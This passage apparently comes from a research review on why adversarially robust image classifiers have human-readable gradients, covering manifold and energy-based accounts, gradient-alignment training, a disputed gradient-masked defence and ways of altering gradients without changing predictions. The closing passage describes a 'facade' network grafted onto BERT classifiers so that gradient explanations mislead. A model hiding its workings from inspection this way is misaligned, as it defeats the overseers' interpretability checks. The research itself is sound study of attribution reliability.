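Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two fractions become equal as the strength $\sigma$ of normally distributed noise shrinks to zero, so a network has one property exactly when it has the other. The proof uses a Taylor expansion, in which a tiny input change $u$ alters the output by about $\nabla_x f\cdot u$. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the average of $(\nabla_x f\cdot u)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f\|^2$. For the off-manifold part of the noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the average is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f-\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2$. Dividing this second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second fraction.

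For example, suppose a linear model takes pictures with only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in all real data. The model $f=x_1+3x_2$ has gradient $(1,3)$ everywhere, with the first component along the data and the second pointing off it. The off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length is therefore $9/(1+9)$, or 90 per cent. If the second weight is reduced to 0.2, the share falls to $0.04/1.04$, or about 4 per cent. The two models have very different gradients but give identical answers on all real data, because $x_2$ is always zero there.

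For real pictures, nearly all directions lead off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues assumed that CIFAR-10 images lie on a 128-dimensional manifold in a space of 3,072 colour values. A gradient pointing in a random direction would therefore lie about 96 per cent off the manifold and look like static.

The theorem is a geometric identity that applies to any smooth function, so it can't by itself explain why training should make the share small. It also covers only tiny changes around a point on the manifold. A large step off a curved manifold can land on another part of it, so the theorem extends further when the manifold curves less. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be fairly smooth, but the theorem still describes the gradient at a photograph and doesn't guarantee what dozens of steps of image synthesis will produce.

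### What an ideal classifier responds to

Some changes along the manifold don't affect the label. If a photograph shows a cat on a lawn, making the grass longer produces another plausible photograph, but the label is still "cat". Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, which is everything else. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels that, when removed, leaves the rest of the image statistically independent of the label.

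They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how common each picture is in each class. If cats and dogs are the only classes, the gradient of its log-probability for "cat" works out as

$$\nabla_x\log p(\text{cat}\mid x)=p(\text{dog}\mid x)\left[\nabla_x\log p(x\mid\text{cat})-\nabla_x\log p(x\mid\text{dog})\right]$$

Each term in the brackets is a score, the direction towards more typical pictures of that class. If lawns are equally common behind cats and dogs, the lawn contributes the same amount to both scores and cancels, leaving only the animal. The argument works for any number of classes, so the ideal classifier's gradients lie on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold.

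This result has two weaknesses. First, the ideal classifier is undefined away from the manifold, where every class has probability zero. Srinivas and colleagues sensibly define it there by assuming a slightly noisy version of the data, but another assumption would give a different classifier in exactly the region where robustness matters. Second, many datasets have no distractor. With a large and varied set of classes, the background usually helps predict the label, so even an ideal gradient could highlight the whole image.

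The theory connects to human perception only through the hypothesis that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues support this hypothesis with experiments on networks and don't derive it from anything known about human vision.

### Why a uniform penalty has an uneven effect

Robust training has no information about where the manifold is. One of the simplest methods adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, which treats all directions alike. But the penalty splits into two parts:

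$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A network must respond to differences between real pictures to tell classes apart, so reducing its on-manifold sensitivity eventually lowers accuracy. Training therefore removes mostly off-manifold sensitivity, which can be reduced without lowering accuracy because no training picture lies off the manifold.

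The two-value example shows the same thing in numbers. Let the correct output be $x_1$, with an average squared value of 1. The objective becomes $(w_1-1)^2+\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, and the best weights are $w_1=1/(1+\lambda)$ and $w_2=0$. Without a penalty, training leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. With $\lambda=0.1$, $w_2$ goes to 0 and $w_1$ is still 0.91. With $\lambda=10$, $w_1$ falls to 0.09 and the model hardly responds to real differences.

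For small $\varepsilon$, the worst $\ell_2$ change of size $\varepsilon$ to an input raises the loss by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training against such changes amounts to a penalty on that length.

Srinivas and colleagues add a known result about linear models. When training penalises large weights, the final weights are a weighted sum of the training pictures, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the gradient is also a weighted sum of training pictures. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks. The split of the penalty assumes that a network can adjust its on-manifold and off-manifold behaviour independently.

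### Tests on real networks

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, smoothness penalties, added noise and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold around each picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them. Then they shifted pictures by a fixed amount along the manifold or off it, and measured how much the ResNet's output changed.

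With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training grew stronger, the off-manifold reaction steadily weakened while the on-manifold reaction stayed about the same, as the argument about penalties implies. At still higher strengths, the on-manifold reaction also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

Equal sensitivity to changes along and off the manifold is a lenient threshold. The CIFAR-10 space has 23 times as many directions off the estimated manifold as along it, so equal reactions to changes of equal size mean that the gradient's off-manifold share is about 96 per cent, the same as for a random direction. The steady fall in off-manifold sensitivity is therefore better evidence than the point where the two sensitivities become equal.

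Srinivas and colleagues then measured how meaningful the gradients look. The ideal comparison would be with the gradients of the Bayes optimal classifier, but nobody has one, so they used the score, which they estimated with a diffusion model. At noise level $\sigma$, the score is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, where $D(x,\sigma)$ is the picture after the diffusion model has removed the noise. They measured the similarity between gradient and score with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activity they cause inside AlexNet, an older image classifier.

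On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked, and then declined. On ImageNet it rose with robustness across a set of ready-made networks. ImageNet-64, a version with small pictures, allowed stronger training, and there both similarity and accuracy eventually fell. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
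|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high | normal | high | like static |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | normal | high | similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | low | low | falls steeply | less similar again |

So more robustness doesn't always mean more alignment. In the MIT experiments with human viewers, the network trained at a limit of 3 also steered people slightly better than the one trained at 10. The simple theory explains why accuracy falls in the last regime, but it doesn't clearly explain why the gradients get worse. In the linear example, a huge penalty shrinks the gradient, but the gradient still points exactly along the data.

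In a further experiment, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, so that the letter carried no information about the label, and added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that a robust network's gradients highlight the informative half of a picture, though both experiments used simple artificial images.

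The weak point is how alignment was measured. No person rated any gradient. Earlier work had found that LPIPS agrees well with human judgements, but it relies here on AlexNet, which was trained on photographs, and pictures of gradients are a different kind of image. The researchers also chose the diffusion model's noise level by how good its score looked, although before making any comparisons.

The score is also an imperfect stand-in for the ideal gradient. By the formula above, the ideal gradient is a difference between scores, in which the background cancels. The score of a single class still contains the background, so a classifier that ignored the background perfectly would not match the score perfectly. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients for all ten classes and compared the total with the score of pictures in general, which can't test whether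 the gradient for "cat" resembles a cat. They repeated the comparison class by class and got the same overall pattern. These results show that robust gradients resemble directions towards typical pictures, which is a weaker claim than that they resemble what people look for.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In an influential rival account, robust training removes useful information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the source of the relabelling experiment that Casper described. As *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises their idea, networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures but don't survive small changes. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $g$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]>0$, and robust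 if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture.

Suppose cat fur shifts colour values by two steps in some fine pattern and dog fur shifts them by two steps the other way. Over thousands of values this is a reliable clue, although people wouldn't notice it. An attacker who may change each value by eight steps can easily replace the cat pattern with the dog pattern. Adversarial training makes that clue useless, so the network has to rely on features too large to overwrite, such as ears and muzzles. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, connect this to legibility by noting that an attack on a robust classifier adds robust features, which look like the data.

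The two accounts differ on what ordinary gradients contain. In the linear example, sensitivity across the data doesn't help classification at all, whereas on the features account, some of the apparent noise carries real information about the class. The relabelling experiment at least partly supports the features account, because a network learned about the real classes from such patterns. The loss of accuracy that usually comes with robust training is also consistent with it.

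An older version of the manifold account allows for both. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, suggested that an ordinary network's category boundary is tilted along directions in which the data vary little. Such directions can still carry information. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so a tilted boundary sends attacks off the manifold, and robust training removes the tilt. They showed this with two clouds of points in a plane. On handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, they also measured how far attack images lay from the nearest picture that a generative network could produce. Attack images made on robust networks lay closer, and closer still when the training attacks had been stronger.

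*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* points out that adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold. These are realistic pictures that a network gets wrong for no reason a person could see. A gradient can therefore lie along the manifold without pointing at anything meaningful, so the first theorem's condition is not sufficient for perceptual alignment. The narrower signal manifold might exclude some of these cases, but only if the misleading pattern carries no information about the label.

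More recent work examines how networks store these features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to keep apart, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the resulting interference is at least part of what attackers exploit. In toy models, changing superposition changed robustness and vice versa. In real networks, they could show only that more robust training led to less superposition, because no one can yet adjust superposition directly there. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that robust training drops the non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. On synthetic data with known features, the dropped ones were exactly the non-robust ones. This may help explain why single units of robust networks tend to produce one recognisable feature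 each. Dropping the features people can't see makes a network's internals look more human, whether or not it combines the remaining features as people do.

### Classifiers as models of the data

A third account starts from the last step of a classifier, where outputs become probabilities. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, reinterpreted the outputs $f_y(x)$ as a statement about how common each combination of picture and label is:

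$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$$

The energy $E$ is low for combinations that the model treats as likely, and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z$ does not depend on the picture, the gradient of the output for "dog" equals $\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x\mid\text{dog})$, which is the score of the class under the model's implied distribution.

Every such classifier implies a distribution over pictures, even if its gradients look like static. It matters whether this distribution resembles the real one, but ordinary training does little to make it do so. Adding the same number to all the class outputs for one picture changes how common the classifier implies that picture is, but leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

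Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain how adversarial training improves the match in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. The usual loss equals $E(x,y)-E(x)$, where $E(x,y)$ is the energy of picture $x$ with label $y$, and $E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ is its energy regardless of label. An attack searches near a real photograph for a point where $E(x,y)$ is high, and training then lowers the energy there. After many rounds, the energy is low and flat around real photographs. In an ordinary network, the low-energy region lies elsewhere, so following the gradient leads away from anything realistic.

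If this is right, other ways of lowering the energy around the data should also make gradients look meaningful. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with random noise, a less efficient way of finding high-energy points. At a noise level of 8/255, the objects in the synthesised pictures were hard to make out. At 16/255 the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24/255 cars, birds and ships were recognisable. The networks had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. This suggests, as the linear example did, that networks can do equally well on real data and still have very different gradients, although the researchers judged the synthesised pictures by eye.

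The link also runs in the other direction, from meaningful gradients to robustness. In *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained an energy-based model of CIFAR-10 pictures and used it as a classifier. It classified only 49.6 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, but it outperformed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under large attacks, which could change each colour value by more than 13 levels. However, the classifier first moved each picture a few steps towards lower energy, which can make attacks seem weaker than they are.

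Attacks do not always raise an image's energy. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers Under the Lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks aiming for any wrong answer produce images with lower energy than the originals, which makes them more typical under the model's implied distribution. Attacks aiming for a particular wrong label raise the energy. The loss formula helps explain the first result, because an attack can raise $E(x,y)-E(x)$ by lowering $E(x)$. Still, the result shows how far a model's implied distribution can be from ours, since an image altered to cause an error can count as more typical than an untouched photograph. In a 2025 follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, the same group reports that training methods that improve robustness also tend to shrink the energy difference between a photograph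 and its attacked copy.

In recent experiments, the networks that best resisted attacks were not the ones that best modelled the data. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured that energy difference on CIFAR-10. It averaged 10.18 for an ordinary network, 1.46 after adversarial training, and 5.93 for a network trained both to classify pictures and to model their distribution. Under attack, these networks classified about 0, 55 and 7 per cent of pictures correctly. Adversarial training mostly left the energy gap between generated pictures and real photographs, which was much smaller for the networks that modelled the data.

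In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained robust ImageNet classifiers to tell real photographs from images generated with the network's own gradients. Robust accuracy here is measured against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 3, and FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
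|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | adversarial only | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50 | with added generative training | 61.31 | 39.96 | 6.87 |
| WRN-50-4 (larger) | adversarial only | 71.25 | 45.86 | 37.33 |
| WRN-50-4 (larger) | with added generative training | 64.45 | 45.84 | 6.23 |

Of the two networks with adversarial training only, the larger is more accurate and more robust, but its synthesised pictures are much worse. Adding generative training greatly improves both networks' pictures but barely changes their robust accuracy. Using either picture quality or robustness to predict the other would therefore have ranked these networks wrongly.

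Yin and colleagues show that their training teaches a network which pictures are possible but not which of those are more common, so even the improved networks don't learn the full distribution of photographs. At the theoretical optimum, $E(x)$ is the same for every real picture. The gradient can then lead from an unrealistic picture to a realistic one, but among realistic pictures it only separates the classes.

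### From the data to human concepts

In both the manifold and energy accounts, robust gradients follow the distribution of the training pictures, and privacy research offers a practical check on this. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a face classifier to reconstruct what a person in its training data looks like. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows that the gradients used in these attacks generally have more recognisable structure when the classifier is more robust. In adversarially trained classifiers, the gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The paper also cites earlier work which found that a model is easier to invert when its gradients lie closer to the data manifold.

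A gradient can follow the data, however, without the model understanding much about them. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the edges in the picture. The correlation was about +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for an ordinary one, although both kinds of gradient highlighted the same object. Robust gradients may therefore be legible largely because they are strong along outlines, whereas ordinary gradients are strong in flat areas. An edge detector would correlate even better with edges, though it has no concepts. But edges can't fully explain the behavior of robust networks, because image synthesis with these networks produces a different object when the target label changes.

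The step from the data distribution to human concepts assumes that the labelled photographs capture what people mean by the label. This assumption can fail under the theory's own definition of a signal, which is whatever carries information about the label in the dataset. If horses appear under blue sky more often than zebras do, the sky is signal, and the Bayes optimal classifier uses it. The classifier that linked "horse" with blue sky in the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues used the sky as the Bayes optimal classifier would. Its gradient could lie perfectly on the signal manifold and still represent a concept of "horse" that people would reject.

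A larger dataset would weaken that link, but a distribution describes what is typical, while human concepts also cover atypical cases. Three-legged dogs are rare in photographs of dogs, but people have no doubt that they are dogs. The score at such a photograph would tend to point towards adding a fourth leg. A person can recognise that change, and even find it natural, without thinking it makes the animal more of a dog.

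The argument also needs some assumption about pictures unlike any in the data, and here the evidence is unfavourable. Salvatore and colleagues collected images that a network assigns to a class with over 90 per cent confidence, starting from random noise, and estimated in how many directions these images vary. They used the participation ratio,

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

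where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ would be ten. That is about the figure for real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks about 250. Robustness brings the network's concept much closer to the size of the human one, but an enormous excess remains.

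The images became recognisable only at high robust accuracy. A network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent produced no recognisable images for any class, while one with 71 per cent produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, which were among its lowest-dimensional classes. The 90 per cent confidence threshold makes this a harsh test, because robust networks are usually only 60 to 70 per cent confident about photographs they classify correctly. The threshold therefore selects images outside the region where most photographs lie. The robust networks also came from an $\ell_\infty$ benchmark, and networks of that type were less effective at steering people in work at MIT. Still, the networks accept with high confidence images that people would not, so their concepts do not match human ones in the strict sense.

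People and networks both learn from the visual world, and if both end up with a good statistical model of it, a network that follows the data will also agree with people. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained in different ways converge on a shared model of reality. *MAME* (2025) cites it as a possible reason why high-level features in people and modern networks agree well, though it also found that the two differ in low-level visual processing. But the hypothesis also applies to ordinary networks trained on the same photographs, whose gradients look like static, so it gives no reason to treat a legible gradient as the sign that a network has converged with people.

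A small change to the digit experiment would show the gap. The letter "A" was a distractor only because it appeared beside every digit. If it had appeared only beside sevens, it would have helped identify them, and a robust network's gradient for "seven" should have shown it clearly. Any viewer could read that gradient and see that the network's concept of a seven includes a letter.

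## Whether human-looking gradients and robustness can come apart

Robust training usually produces gradients that people can read. Readable gradients are evidence about a network only if the reverse also holds, so that a network with readable gradients should be robust, or at least work differently from one whose gradients look like static. Experiments give good support for this reverse link, but several methods produce readable gradients or attack images from networks that attackers can easily fool.

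### Training for readable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have readable gradients without ever showing them an attacked or noisy picture. They added a term to the ordinary classification loss $\ell$:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the network's output for class $c$, and $g(x,c)$ is a target gradient, the direction in which picture $x$ should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, so the term depends on the gradient's direction and not its length. This matters because shortening gradients is already a known way to make a network robust.

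Nobody has the true target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the current picture towards an example of the class, which can be one arbitrary training photograph, the average of all the training photographs in the class, or the photograph in the class that lies nearest to the current picture. The fourth comes from a diffusion model:

$$g(x,c)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

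By Bayes' rule, this difference between two scores equals the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$, which is the gradient an ideal classifier would have. They estimated it at a medium noise level because less noise gave meaningless directions and more noise gave directions unrelated to the picture.

They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The attacks could change each picture by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm or 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each network classified correctly. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-18.

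| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | ViT, unaltered | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Target: one photograph | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Target: class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Target: nearest photograph | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
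| Target: diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

With ResNet-18, every kind of target raised robust accuracy under the $\ell_2$ limit from zero to over 40 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 to 15 points. The diffusion targets came fairly close to adversarial training there and clearly outperformed it on the transformer under the $\ell_2$ limit. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, they gave 66.0 per cent accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 46.3 per cent for the better of two adversarially trained networks. A larger $\lambda$ made the gradients look better and the network more robust.

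In the same work, Ganz and colleagues show why this happens with a small example in which two classes of points lie along a straight line in a plane. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly but failed on all of them under attack, while a network trained with nearest-neighbour targets still got 75.5 per cent right. Because all the neighbours lie on the line, the targets point along it, and training removes the network's response to changes that leave the line. The network therefore gains off-manifold robustness without being trained on attacks.

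The results are good evidence that readable gradients and robustness are linked, but weaker evidence that the model's concepts match human ones. In the one-photograph version, the "horse" gradient at every picture is trained to point towards the same photograph of a horse. That target contains no information about what horses have in common, yet it gave slightly more robustness than the nearest-neighbour target. The transformer results include an exception. Ganz and colleagues judged that the three simpler targets made the transformer's gradients more aligned than those of the ordinary network, but robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed at about 0.2 per cent. They judged alignment by eye, from large attacks towards a chosen class, because there was no agreed way to measure it.

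### A defence with readable attack images

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a classifier to support it.

The network receives each 32-pixel-wide CIFAR picture together with copies reduced to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. Small extra classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer leaves most earlier layers largely unaffected. A voting rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that a single overconfident classifier can't decide the answer. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores,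 then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class from all the scores for that class. The final score for each class is the median or, for example, the third-highest of what remains.

The strongest version without adversarial training combined three such classifiers. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it scored about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100. The best published figures at the time were 73.7 and 42.7 per cent, both from adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 test pictures, so it has a standard error of about four points.

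With changes of up to 128/255 allowed, attacks on the new defence turned a pear into two apples, a cloud into a snowy mountain, and an elephant green and spiky like a dinosaur. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced pictures of all hundred CIFAR-100 classes, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe as easily recognisable. An ordinary network gave noise, and the best adversarially trained network gave only suggestive patterns. If more recognisable images meant greater robustness, the new defence should have been the most robust of the three.

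The defence was less robust than it first appeared. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed around how a particular defence works. In the corrected version of their paper, robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. They used a version of the defence from a public demonstration notebook, which may explain why their starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72 per cent.

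### How a masked gradient can still look good

In gradient masking, an attack fails because the gradient does not reliably point towards nearby errors, even when there are many. Zhang and colleagues attribute the masking to the defence's randomness and the way it combines votes.

Because of the randomness, two calculations on the same picture give different gradients, so a step that works against one random draw may not work against the next. The voting rule causes a similar problem. The median score for a class comes from one or two voters at any moment, and the gradient mostly reflects those voters. Once the attack has changed their scores, other voters set the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game and count it as an advantage. But it mainly hinders attackers who follow the raw gradient. An adaptive attacker can average the gradient over many random draws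 and use a smoother voting rule to choose a direction, while still testing the result on the real defence.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for masking by replacing the last step of the voting rule with a plain average. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8 to 39.1 per cent, and they argued that a drop to near zero would have indicated masking. However, the network in this test had received some adversarial training. The random noise and shifts were also still in place, so the test would not have removed any masking they caused.

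The readable images made the defence more convincing, perhaps even more than its resistance to strong attacks did, as Zhang and colleagues observe. This is natural, since following a useless gradient ought to lead nowhere. But a gradient can be good enough to draw an apple and still too coarse to find a small error. With changes of up to 128/255 and 400 steps to make them, a direction that is roughly right on average is enough to draw the apple. An error within 8/255 may depend on fine detail in particular pixels, which a gradient can miss even when it gets the coarse shape right.

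The design of this defence makes such a split likely. When the gradient passes back through the copy that is 4 pixels wide, it spreads over blocks about 8 pixels wide in the full picture, and averaging over random shifts blurs fine detail further. The resulting gradient is smooth and tends to look like an object, even if the network still responds to fine patterns. This also weakens the argument that masking was unlikely in the early robust networks because their gradients led to recognisable pictures. The argument still has some force for those networks, since they used no random inputs or voting, but readable gradients can't replace testing with a stronger attack.

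### The dispute over the attack

The first version of the critique reported robust accuracy close to zero, partly because of a bug. Stanislav Fort, who is also a co-author of the 2026 work with Salvatore and Ganguli, found the bug when he could not reproduce the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its own change within 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's output rather than the original picture. The changes added up to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255, which is enough noise to hide the picture. Zhang and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

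The main finding still holds with the limit properly enforced. The attack removes more than four-fifths of the defence's apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 and about seven-tenths on CIFAR-100, though these results no longer support the claim that the defence has almost no robustness. Fort also ran his own bounded attack on a stronger version of the defence, with voters at all 54 layers of a large network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 46 per cent for a classifier of this kind, so his attack also removed much of the robustness. A better attack might lower the figure further.

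Fort also argues that if an attack really changes what a picture shows, the network's new answer should not count as an error. He found that bounded attacks on the stronger version often changed pictures in ways that also affected people. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible labels. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network did.

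The principle is sound, and Bartoldson and colleagues had already supported it with far more pictures. Two pictures are much weaker evidence, especially with a short list of answers and no comparison with attacks on an ordinary network. The principle also can't explain most of the drop in accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people classify the attack images for their defence correctly about 90 per cent of the time. If people did about as well on the attack images for this defence, changes in what the pictures show would explain roughly ten points of error, but the defence misclassifies 89 per cent of pictures under the corrected attack. Showing those attacked pictures to people would test this directly.

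The hypothesis stays consistent if we count the adaptive attacks as the typical ones, because a defence whose adaptive attacks look like noise then never had readable attacks. But this makes the hypothesis much less useful. We would have to find the strongest attack before judging readability, and by then we would already have measured the robustness that readability was supposed to predict.

### Shifting every class score at once

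The problem can also lie in the gradient itself. A classifier turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every picture, on or off the data manifold. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

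For example, let $g(x)=a\cdot x$, where $a$ is a drawing of a cat stored as a list of pixel values. The gradient of $g$ is $a$, so if the values in $a$ are large enough, the logit gradient for every class at every picture looks like the cat. The network's answers and robustness do not change.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar alteration on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. The test used heatmaps that mark the parts of a picture that matter for a class, based on the network's last convolutional layer. After the alteration, heatmaps calculated from the logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those calculated from the probabilities did not change.

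The shift cancels in the gradient of a log-probability for the same reason:

$$\nabla_x\log p_i=\nabla_x f_i-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x f_j$$

Because the probabilities add up to one, a $\nabla g$ added to every $\nabla f_j$ cancels out. The objective of Ganz and colleagues acts on the raw outputs, so a network could match whatever part of the target gradients all classes share through a shift that doesn't change its answers. The robustness they measured can't have come from such a shift.

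Probability gradients have their own weakness, which is that a tiny change to the loss can change them a lot. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. The loss then changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its slope with respect to each pixel value can change by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by up to 10. When a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are also close to zero, so a small disturbance can dominate the gradient.

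Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients often have visible structure in practice, since they could look like anything. They answered with the idea behind the energy accounts of robust training, that a logit gradient describes the distribution of pictures the network implies. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 so that the implied distribution matched the real one better in some and worse in others. They then generated pictures by raising a class logit and measured how often a separate network classified them as the intended class.

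| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated pictures recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Towards the data distribution | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Away from the data distribution | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The network with by far the worst pictures classified real photographs better than the one trained towards the data distribution. Srinivas and Fleuret don't describe any of the pictures as realistic, but the pictures differ greatly between networks. They judged the gradients of the network in the last row, which was trained with a penalty on gradient length, to be highly aligned. This conflicts with a remark by Ganz and colleagues that earlier work with such penalties did not produce aligned gradients.

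Another test measured how well the ordinary network still classified a picture after the pixels that a gradient marked as least important were blanked out. Gradients from the penalised network and from the one trained towards the data distribution identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A readable gradient can therefore show which parts of a picture matter to a classifier, even when it comes from a different network. Passing this kind of test shows that a gradient fits the picture and the task, but not that it reveals how its own network works.

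### Adding a part that takes over the gradient

Whoever builds a network can also change its gradients on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this with text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. They trained a small second network, the facade, and added its outputs to those of the original. They trained the facade to spread its predictions evenly over the classes, so that it hardly affected the answer, and to have steep gradients at chosen words. They could present the result as a single larger model by interleaving the weights of the two networks.

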